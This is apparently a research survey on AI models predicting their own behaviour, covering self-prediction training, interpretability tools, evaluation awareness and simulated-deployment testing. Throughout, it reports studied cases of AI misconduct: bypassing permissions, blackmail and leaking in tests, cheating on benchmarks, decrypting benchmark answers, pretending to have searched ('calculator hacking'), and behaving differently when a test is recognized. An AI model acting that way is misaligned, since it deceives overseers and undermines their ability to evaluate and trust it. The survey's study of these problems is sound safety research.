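Karvonen and colleagues first used the claims to test interpretability tools, which are meant to show what happens inside a model. Claude Opus 4.8 read a transcript and estimated how likely each claim was to be true. In some versions it could also use one of three tools that read the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. An activation oracle answers questions about the activations, a natural-language autoencoder describes them in words, and a sparse autoencoder lists the features that are active.

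None of the tools helped. Opus scored 0.814 from the transcript alone and between 0.808 and 0.812 with a tool, on a ranking scale where guessing scores 0.5. GPT-5.5 didn't benefit either, and Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped from 0.793 to 0.654 with the natural-language autoencoder.

The outputs usually described both the edited part of the prompt and the behavior, but almost never connected the two. The natural-language autoencoder stated the causal link for three of 479 true claims. The predictor had to guess at the link from a lot of loosely related text, and most of the clues were already available to it in the transcript.

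The researchers didn't let the tools change anything inside the model, because that would come close to running the experiment. Methods that do make such changes might therefore work better. The tools had succeeded in earlier tests on models trained to have a secret behavior, perhaps because a planted secret stands out more than an ordinary word in the prompt.

According to Karvonen and colleagues, this matters for the reports that companies publish about new models. A statement such as "the model viewed its permissions bypass as legitimate" is reassuring only because it suggests that the model wouldn't have bypassed the permissions if it had viewed doing so as illegitimate. They recommend treating this counterfactual claim as only suggestive when it rests on these tools. Such reports would also be more informative if they showed what a careful reader of the transcript would have concluded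 without the tools.

### When explanations did help

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) reached a more hopeful result in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. The models they tested made yes-or-no decisions about people or situations described by a few features. For example, a model decided whether a patient had heart disease and explained why. A second model then predicted the first model's decision about a similar patient, with at most two features changed. It predicted once without the explanation and once with it.

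The researchers measure the benefit as a share of the possible improvement:

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If a predictor is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the normalized gain is 9 points out of a possible 30, or 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the normalized gain ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, and accuracy improved by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. Even perfect explanations couldn't have produced a gain of 100%, because the models didn't always make the same decision twice. For Qwen3 32B, the gain was 35.6% and the highest possible gain was 77.8%.

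Some explanations misled the predictors. In about 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors made the wrong prediction after reading the explanation. For example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue and explained that it avoids active interventions when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved, although its explanation implied that it would let the car continue again.

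Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar test on their own material and found that ordinary models' explanations of their unexpected behavior didn't help any of five predictors, from the small Gemma 3 12B to Opus 4.8. Since these included weak predictors, the difference in results isn't just that strong predictors need less explanation.

The tasks are the more likely reason. A patient record contains only a few features, so an explanation that names the important ones is nearly a prediction of what happens when one of them changes. The conversations in CHIVE are long, and the investigator picked behaviors because they were surprising. The causes of such behaviors are often things a model wouldn't think to mention. In one example, Qwen3 8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14. It always picked *Phineas and Ferb*, and in its written reasoning it cited the show's popularity. But the show was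 first on the list, and when the investigator moved it to the end, the model picked it only 4 times out of 30.

Mayne and colleagues' results also vary widely between tasks, even with the same models and method. The average normalized gain was 42.8% for diabetes and 6.0% for moral dilemmas. Blandfort and Pawar's questions differ again, because they ask about a rate across many situations rather than a decision the model has just made and can explain. So explanations are probably worth reading when a model decides from a short list of recorded factors, as in lending, but an agent's explanation of a strange command is better treated as a hypothesis to test.

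### Training models to predict themselves

A company could train its models to predict their own behavior better. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B and Qwen3.5 397B on claims about their own behavior and tested them on a task that wasn't in the training data. Each model first answered a question whose prompt contained a hint, either the user's opinion on a personal dispute or a suggested answer to an exam question. The model then predicted whether its answer would change without the hint. The accuracies below are calculated from the hit rates and false-alarm rates that the researchers report.

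| Model and hint | Before training | After training | Opus 4.8, reading the same transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, user's opinion | 50% | 87% | 78% |
| Qwen3 8B, exam answer | 50% | 65% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5 397B, user's opinion | 50% | 56% | 65% |
| Qwen3.5 397B, exam answer | 59% | 72% | 80% |

Before training, the smaller model predicted a change nearly every time and the larger one almost never did, so both were close to guessing. Training helped in every case. The larger model had produced its training data by investigating itself, so its improvement doesn't come from copying a stronger investigator. But only the smaller model beat an outsider who read the transcript, and only on users' opinions. On new CHIVE claims, both trained models performed about as well as Opus.

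Training models to explain their behavior in their own words worked less well. The trained models' explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the models confidently named specific edits that often had no effect.

#### Training changes the behavior

The labels in such training describe the model's behavior before training, so if training changes that behavior, the model may learn to give outdated descriptions of itself. Blandfort and Pawar encountered this problem when they trained four models on records of the models' own yes-bias, meaning how much more often a model endorses something when endorsing it requires answering "yes" instead of "no". The training shifted the bias itself, by an average of 27 percentage points in Llama 3.3 70B and 5 in Gemma 4 31B. A tester therefore has to measure the behavior again after training and score the model's new self-predictions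 against that measurement.

Even then, an improvement can be misleading. After training, Gemma's self-predictions about demographic bias improved by 0.41 in correlation. But predictions of Gemma's behavior based on other models' behavior also improved, by 0.12, because training had made Gemma behave more like them. The remaining 0.29 might be specific to Gemma. The benefit didn't extend consistently to other evaluations.

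Karvonen and colleagues tried to prevent the problem by penalizing Qwen3 8B during training whenever its ordinary responses moved away from the original model's. Its behavior stayed almost the same. The penalty did not improve its self-predictions, but a company could use this method to train a finished product without changing how it responds to users.

#### What one kind of training doesn't teach

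Skill at one kind of self-prediction may not carry over to another. Blandfort and Pawar trained models to predict simple properties of their next response, such as its second word. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy rose from 45.8% to 73.6% on kinds of behavior left out of the training, but its ability to predict its general tendencies barely changed, from +0.18 to +0.19. As an interpretation that still needs testing, they suggest that the next response is already partly present in the computation that produces it, so training only has to teach the model to read it out, whereas no single computation contains the model's average behavior over hundreds of situations.

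Results with planted hints can also overstate how well a method works. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, rewarded models for written reasoning that let another model predict their answers to altered questions. The method raised the score by 35 points when the alteration removed a hint, such as a professor's opinion, but raised accuracy by 2 points when they used it on more varied alterations. The comparison is inexact because the two scores measure slightly different things and the researchers deliberately chose varied questions that were hard to predict. Even so, models that had learned to acknowledge hints in favor of an answer didn't get better at acknowledging hints against one.

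Training can even make false reports more confident. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) studies small add-ons that make a model describe behavior someone has secretly trained into it. An earlier add-on, trained on other models, missed some of the behaviors entirely. In those cases, the model described the wrong behavior more than 95% of the time instead of reporting that it had found nothing. The paper's own add-on found all seven behaviors and roughly halved the false reports, but it requires the data used to plant the behavior, which an outside auditor may not have.

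### Testing for privileged access

Good self-predictions after training don't show privileged access, because another model might have learned just as much from the same data. The usual test is to train the model and a second model on the same records of the first model's behavior. If the first model predicts its own behavior better than the second does, it may be using information that isn't in the records.

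Karvonen and colleagues ran this test with Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, using 23,944 training examples in each direction. Each model predicted the other's behavior as well as the other model did.

The test comes from Binder and colleagues (2024). Hase and Potts cite them as showing that a model can predict its own output for a given input more accurately than another model can, while Karvonen and colleagues cite them as finding no privileged access. These descriptions are compatible because the first concerns properties of a single response, like the ones Blandfort and Pawar used, and the second concerns whether a hint changed the answer.

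But the evidence on hints is mixed. Karvonen and colleagues report that Li and colleagues (2026) did find privileged access with hints, using the same two models as Karvonen's team. Karvonen's team isn't sure why the results differ. The advantage may be fragile, or it may appear only once both models have learned everything they can from the records, which would take longer with varied behavior than with hints.

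The target could also win this test without any special insight if the other model had too little data to learn habits the target already has. Blandfort and Pawar therefore prefer to compare self-predictions with the measured behavior of other models, because that comparison doesn't depend on how well an imitator has learned.

Mayne and colleagues looked for privileged access without any training. They replaced each model's explanation with one written by a different model that had made the same decision. The original explanations gave a normalized gain 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher, depending on the model family. The advantage also appeared in Gemma 3, which doesn't write out private reasoning first, so private reasoning can't fully account for it.

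This is good evidence that the explanations are specific to the model, though the effect is small. If predictors are wrong about 30% of the time without an explanation, the effect amounts to roughly one extra correct prediction in 100. It is weaker evidence of privileged access, because the other models were given only one decision each time, while the original model could draw on all its usual habits. Another model given a few hundred of the original model's decisions might have written equally useful explanations. When Karvonen and colleagues provided that kind of record, the original model's advantage disappeared, although their task was also different.

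### Examples in the prompt can change the answer

A self-prediction can also depend on what else is in the prompt. In *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models*, Konrad altered the internal activations of three open models in ways associated with emotion-like states, and asked the models for counterfactual reports about those states, using prompts that included example answers. When the examples came from a different alteration, the reports shifted toward those answers, even though the alteration applied to the model had not changed. Stating which mechanism the question was about reduced the shift.

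Blocked actions create the same kind of identification problem. If the examples always match the alteration, a correct report could come from the model's internal state or from the examples, and collecting more matching cases won't show which. Konrad recommends keeping the alteration fixed and changing the examples before treating an accurate report as evidence of self-knowledge. A tester can do the same with ordinary self-predictions by asking the question several times with different surrounding text. If the answer changes with the surrounding text while the model's behavior stays the same, the answer isn't a reliable report of that behavior.

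### Questionnaires and agents

Many safety tests are questionnaires that describe a dilemma in a few sentences and ask the model what it would do, often giving it two or three answers to choose from. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that the answers are poor evidence about agents built on the same model. A tester who treats them as good evidence has to assume that the answers still hold when software gives the model tools and memory, and that they generalize from the described situations to all the others the agent may meet.

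The argument rests on four differences between answering a questionnaire and working as an agent:

- The input is different. A questionnaire might state that the company will replace the model tomorrow and ask whether it would secretly copy itself. A real agent would have to notice this in an email, among lunch plans and a fire-safety policy.
- The output is different. An agent doesn't choose between "copy" and "don't copy". It issues a long series of commands, each of which may look harmless.
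- The agent acts repeatedly and reacts to the results, so small deviations can grow.
- The surrounding software prompts the agent to plan and stores information for it, which changes how the model processes the situation.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite some direct evidence for the gap. In experiments, models refused harmful requests in a chat but carried out the same requests as agents. They also point out that small changes in wording can change a model's answer to a questionnaire. If a model gives different answers to two descriptions of the same situation, at least one answer must be wrong about what the model would do.

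Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that their evidence is preliminary and that the question is empirical. They mention other studies in which stated preferences did predict behavior in particular settings. A questionnaire can still be useful if someone has checked its answers against an agent's behavior, using the protocol above. It can also measure other things, such as whether a model can tell which action most people would consider wrong.

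More realistic questions may not be enough to make a model's predictions about itself accurate. In the tests of blackmail and leaking, Blandfort and Pawar showed the models the complete instructions and every email, about 12,000 characters for each situation. The models still almost always estimated their own rate of harmful actions at 0%, although seven of the twelve entries acted harmfully in some runs.

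## Extending the result to branches that can never be run

A tester can score a self-prediction only by running the branch it describes. The scored predictions therefore cover only branches that can be run, such as those that involve editing a prompt or running a command in a safe copy of the system. A safety team often cares more about other branches, such as those where an action would reach real customers or the situation is too dangerous to stage.

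Suppose a model makes 1,000 self-predictions. The tester can check 300 of them and finds that 240 (80%) are right. The other 700 could all be wrong or all be right, so accuracy over the whole set is between 24% (240/1,000) and 94% (940/1,000). These are worst-case bounds, like those for the blocked actions.

To apply the 80% to all 1,000, the tester has to assume that the model is right about uncheckable situations as often as about checkable ones. In general:

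overall accuracy = 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × accuracy on the unchecked predictions

If the team needs an overall accuracy of 70%, the model must be right about at least 66% of the unchecked predictions, which is 14 points below its accuracy on the checked ones.

The assumption would be safe if the tester had drawn the 300 at random from the 1,000. But testers check whichever branches they can run, and the reason they can't run a branch may also affect how the model behaves in it. For example, a model might be more careful with a deletion that it can't undo, and its self-predictions might not reflect that.

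### Holding out whole kinds of situation

Testers often adjust the wording of the question or correct for the flattering bias to improve the predictions. If they then score the predictions on random situations from the same pool, they learn only how well the adjustments work on similar situations. A harder test is to make the adjustments using all but one kind of situation, score the predictions on the kind left out, and repeat this for each kind.

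Suppose the 300 checked predictions cover four kinds, with these results:

| Kind left out | Checked | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Code edits in a copy of the project | 75 | 69 (92%) |
| File deletions in a copy of the server | 75 | 66 (88%) |
| Emails to simulated customers | 75 | 57 (76%) |
| Purchases in a simulated shop | 75 | 48 (64%) |

The average is still 80%. But if the unchecked predictions mostly concern real emails and purchases, the last two rows are a better guide. Together they give 70%, which would put overall accuracy at 73%. Using only the last row's 64% would put it at 69%, just short of what the team needs.

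Neither figure is a lower bound, because an untested kind could be worse than all four. Checking more simulated purchases wouldn't change that, because the sample for estimating how much accuracy varies between kinds is four, not 300. The best kinds to leave out are those that differ from the rest in the way the unrunnable branches do, for instance by involving more people or being harder to undo.

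### Runnable tests as a proxy

CHIVE, the collection of measured prompt edits described in the last section, has the same limitation. Anyone who can sample the model can run the edit, so a tool that predicts the result isn't useful in itself. Karvonen and colleagues raise this objection and accept it.

Some argue that people most need interpretability tools where nothing else can check the answer, such as when asking whether a model recognized a test without mentioning it. Nobody can measure how often a tool is right in such cases, because that requires known answers, which come from branches that someone can run. The best substitute is to test the tool on questions of the same form that an experiment can settle, such as why the model did something unusual. A tool that improves on these questions may also be more reliable where answers can't be checked, and a tool that fails on them will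 probably fail on harder ones.

Karvonen and colleagues' main caveat is that the causes a prompt edit can test may not overlap much with the causes people use the tools to find. For example, an edit can directly test the effect of a parameter's name, but not of an unspoken suspicion, because the suspicion isn't in the prompt. The researchers are somewhat optimistic because many of their edits work by changing how the model interprets its input, which is also internal to the model.

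The argument is more convincing about failure than about success. If a tool can't connect a parameter name with a coding mistake, there is little reason to trust it about a hidden motive. But even failure isn't conclusive, because the same tools did find planted secrets, and nobody knows yet whether an unspoken suspicion is more like a planted secret or a parameter name.

### Forecasters trained on reruns

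Another approach is to train a separate model to predict the original model's behavior. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland, 2026) does this for two small models that write out their reasoning before answering. Its "behavior forecaster" reads the prompt, reasoning and answer from a single run. One version predicts how likely another run is to give the same answer, and the other predicts how much deleting each part of the prompt would lower that likelihood.

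The researchers got the training data by running the branches, 10 times with each prompt and 10 times with each shortened prompt. The forecaster starts as a copy of the model it makes predictions about, and training adjusts the whole copy. For the deletion task, the researchers pasted the prompt in again after the answer. A language model processes text in order, so the forecaster can relate each part of the prompt to the reasoning that followed it only when it reaches the repeated prompt.

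They compared the forecaster with two much larger models that read the same runs without any training for the task. They also tried two simple measures, the attention from the final answer to each part of the prompt and the probability the model gave that answer. The table shows rank correlations with the measured behavior of Qwen3.5-2B, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than guessing.

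| Predictor | Effect of deletions | Same answer on a rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Trained forecaster | 0.653 | 0.740 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, reading the run | 0.522 | 0.267 |
| GPT-5.4, reading the run | 0.417 | 0.224 |
| Simple measure at the final answer | 0.016 | 0.206 |

The forecaster also needed less than one ten-thousandth of the larger models' estimated compute. Levy and colleagues conclude that the written reasoning contains information that an ordinary reader misses. Their results support this for reruns, where the correlation for the second model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, dropped from 0.568 to 0.316 when the forecaster didn't see the reasoning. For deletions, the correlation dropped only from 0.723 to 0.714, so the forecaster hardly needed the reasoning.

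For branches that nobody can run, the important result is how well the forecaster does on a new kind of problem. The researchers trained it on two data sets and tested it on a third, first without further training and then after brief training on that set.

| Data set left out | Deletions, before and after | Reruns, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Factual claims | 0.368, 0.641 | 0.242, 0.539 |
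| Logic puzzles | 0.446, 0.661 | 0.005, 0.438 |
| Math word problems | 0.650, 0.846 | 0.118, 0.193 |

The extra training requires reruns of the new kind of problem. If those are impossible, only the first number in each pair applies, and for reruns of logic puzzles that number is no better than guessing. The forecaster did better when the new problems were more similar to its training data. After training on other factual claims, it scored 0.565 for deletions on claims about numbers, better than both larger models.

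The data for the deletion task are also selected, because the researchers kept only prompts on which the model gave the same answer in at least 70% of runs, much as *ReplayRCA* kept only stable runs. All three data sets consist of problems with short answers that a program can compare, which are very different from an agent's decision about whether to delete a backup. Levy and colleagues say practical use would require much broader training.

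### What behavior alone can establish

The forecasters' limits might come from too little data. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask what an observer could conclude from unlimited data. Their theory makes three main assumptions about the agent:

- It acts as if it had a world model, which the theory represents as a structural causal model. This doesn't have to describe how the agent works inside.
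- It is competent. In the environment where the observer watches it, its beliefs about the effects of each decision are correct. Bellot and colleagues call this grounding.
- It chooses the decision with the highest expected utility according to its world model, and the observer can measure that utility.

The observer also needs to have seen the results of every decision. The question is what the agent would choose in a new environment.

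The preference gap between two decisions, *d* and *e*, is the expected utility of *d* minus that of *e*, according to the agent's world model. Many world models fit the same observations. If the gap is positive in all of them, the observer can rule out *e*, because the agent will prefer *d* whichever one it has.

Theorem 1 covers an environment in which something fixes a condition that used to vary. In the simplest case, when the outcome is success or failure and the agent has no other information about the case, the lowest possible gap is

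lowest preference gap = *S* + *F* − 1

Here *S* is the probability that the condition already holds and *d* succeeds, and *F* is the probability that the condition already holds and *e* fails. Both come from the old environment. The observer can rule out *e* if and only if this number is positive for some alternative *d*.

#### The medical example

Bellot and colleagues illustrate this with an AI that chooses between two treatments. The new environment contains patients who also take a second drug, which brings everyone's blood pressure to the same level. There are five equally common types of patient:

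| Patient type | Blood pressure already at that level | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Fails | Works |
| 2 | No | Fails | Works |
| 3 | No | Works | Fails |
| 4 | Yes | Works | Works |
| 5 | No | Fails | Fails |

Treatment 1 works for 60% of patients and treatment 0 for 40%, so the AI currently prefers treatment 1. The second drug changes nothing for types 1 and 4, who make up 40% of patients. The AI has never seen what happens to the remaining patients at the new blood pressure, so its world model could imply anything about them.

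In the worst case for treatment 1, the AI believes that treatment 1 would fail for all of those patients and that treatment 0 would work for all of them. Treatment 1 would then work for 40% of patients and treatment 0 for 80%, a gap of −0.4. The formula gives the same result because *S* is 0.4 (types 1 and 4), *F* is 0.2 (type 1), and 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4.

In the worst case for treatment 0, it would work for only 20% of patients and treatment 1 would work for all of them, a gap of −0.8. In the formula, *S* is 0.2 (type 4) and *F* is 0, because treatment 1 never fails when blood pressure is already at that level.

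Both lower limits are negative, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. Bellot and colleagues give two world models that fit the records equally well. In one, the AI expects treatment 1 to work for 80% of patients on the second drug and treatment 0 for 20%. In the other, it expects treatment 1 to work for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%, so it would switch to treatment 0.

The formula implies that *S* and *F* can add up to more than 1 only if the condition already held in more than half of the observed cases, averaged over the two decisions. This is discouraging for safety teams, because the situations they worry about are usually much rarer.

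#### Several environments, or an unknown change

Observing the agent in several environments helps. Suppose a tester wants to know what an agent would do with administrator rights and no user present. Each condition holds independently in 60% of ordinary sessions, so both hold in 36%. Even if the safe action always succeeded in those sessions and the risky one always failed, the lowest gap would be 0.36 + 0.36 − 1, or −0.28.

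Now suppose the tester also observes the agent in an environment where it always has administrator rights, and it has the same perfect record when no user is present. No user is present 60% of the time, so the lowest gap is 0.6 + 0.6 − 1, or +0.2, and the tester can rule out the risky action. Bellot and colleagues' Theorem 2 covers such combinations, provided the agent is competent in each environment.

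If the agent knows that something has changed but not how, Theorem 3 applies. The lowest gap is then −1 for every pair of decisions, whatever the records contain, so the observer can't rule out anything. Partial information about the change can help. In a variant of the medical example, the AI moves to older patients, and everyone knows that 90% of them have the blood pressure in question, up from 40%. The lower limits are then about −0.55 for treatment 1 and −1 for treatment 0.

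#### Weaker assumptions

Real agents won't meet the assumptions exactly, so Bellot and colleagues relax them one at a time.

| Assumption in the medical example | Lowest gap, treatment 1 over 0 | Lowest gap, treatment 0 over 1 |
|---|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Beliefs can be off by up to 10 percentage points | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The AI has a different goal, met in at least 90% of successes | −0.64 | −0.82 |
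| The AI has a different goal, with no known connection to success | −1 | −1 |

The second row comes from random sampling, which didn't quite reach the worst case. Lowering the relevant probabilities by the full 10 points gives −0.6 and −0.9. An agent that ignores small differences in utility is also harder to predict, because the lowest gap has to exceed the smallest difference the agent responds to. Knowledge of how the environment works can narrow the limits again.

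Modest errors in the agent's beliefs therefore do limited damage, but not knowing its goal removes all the information. This is a serious problem for safety work, because agents with unknown goals are among the main things people want to detect. But the theory allows every world model that fits the records, including ones that training would probably never produce. The forecasters did better than guessing on most unfamiliar problems, so real models have some regularities that an observer can use. Relying on such a regularity is a further assumption that needs its own evidence.

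### Models that recognize a test

Test recognition is an extreme case of the same problem. If every observation comes from a test that the model recognizes, the condition "this is not a test" never holds, so *S* and *F* are both zero and the lowest gap is −1.

Current models are good at recognizing tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 evaluation transcripts from 333 transcripts of real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on a ranking scale where guessing scores 0.5, and the newest model in each commercial family did best. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 classify its own sessions. It labeled 98.9% to 100% of sessions from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. It relied largely on obvious signs, such as exam-style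 questions.

Recognizing a test doesn't always change what a model does in it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found only a weak connection between recognizing a test and behaving differently in it in open models. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models' decisions in agent safety tests with similar decisions in production. All six did worse in the tests, though models trying to behave well when tested would be expected to do better. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for made a large one, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved the success rate in opposite directions. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, Qwen3-32B likewise complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated a request as a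 test of ability rather than safety.

One recent model did react to being told about a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs in one environment. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began by stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior. The same statement lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result very tentative. The result may also be compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's, because the prompt told the model what the benchmark measures as well as that it was in one.

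Recognizing a test can also make a model look more capable. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognized a web-search benchmark and decrypted its answers. Because recognition can raise or lower scores, testers can't correct for it by adding a fixed amount to each one.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic linked a model's recognition that it was being evaluated to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. The link is also a counterfactual claim, and it rests on interpretability tools, which did not help with CHIVE's edits.

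### Why the unwatched branch is hard to create

To measure the effect of recognition, a tester would have to remove the model's belief that it is in a test and leave everything else the same. Nobody can edit a belief that cleanly. A prompt which says that nobody is watching is itself suspicious, since real users have no reason to write that. Other methods have problems too:

- **Removing mentions of the test.** Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained coding models to use type hints (optional notes about what kind of data a program expects) more often in tests. They then regenerated the models' reasoning until it no longer mentioned a test. One model still used type hints 7.0 percentage points more often in tests, and another 65.3 points more often.
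- **Suppressing the belief inside the model.** A talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, describes an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Suppressing internal features associated with fake or suspicious content made the model mention tests less and misbehave more. Recognition may therefore have been improving its results. But a model with weaker suspicion in general may also behave differently for other reasons.
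- **Making the scenario more realistic.** *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that recognition depends on how plausible the task is, not on how realistic the scenario is. Convincing file names and emails won't help much if nobody would ask for such a thing, and many dangerous situations are implausible.

Some recognition of a test is harmless. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) uses real coding sessions from inside the UK AI Security Institute to separate suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the test environment. If people bring the same tasks to the model in real use, it will be just as suspicious there, so the test will still be representative. Suspicion caused by the environment is the greater threat to validity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a frontier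 model because the model too often mentioned being tested.

### Tests built from real usage

A company can test a new model on real conversations instead of imitations of them. Williams and colleagues take past conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. They count how often the replies show each kind of misbehavior and use the rates as forecasts. After release, they check the forecasts against the rates in real traffic, which is rarely done for self-predictions.

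They tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series. When a kind of misbehavior became at least 1.5 times more or less common after release, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For prohibited content alone it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a test made of difficult past prompts. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate overall than assuming nothing would change from the previous model, mainly because many rates hardly changed. The method was more useful for the rates that did change.

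The new replies also looked much less like test answers. On three measures of test recognition, the simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of real ones. However, GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations it had started itself, whereas in a forecast before release, the new model continues a conversation that an older model started. Li and colleagues found that how much a conversation looks like real use depends partly on which model wrote it, even after another model rewrites up to nine of the last messages. The low recognition rate may therefore not carry over fully to new models.

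The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation software and the real system. When they removed these differences, the largest remaining error was a factor of about 2.5.

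Agents are harder to simulate because their tools depend on files and services that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the company wants to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model invent the tool results, and gave it the original session, the code as it was at the time and read-only access to some services. A judge asked to pick the real session from a pair was wrong 49.5% of the time, about as often as if it had guessed. This shows that the invented results are plausible, but a plausible result can still differ from what the command would have returned.

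Past conversations also can't show what people will do with abilities the older model lacked. Rare failures are easy to miss. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10% chance of containing at least one. Finding none in a million establishes, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about three per million.

Finally, real conversations show how a model behaves when it believes the user is real, but they are still watched, and the model may expect the company to keep logs and check them. Its behavior when it is confident that nobody will ever look is a different branch, which the company can't record without looking.
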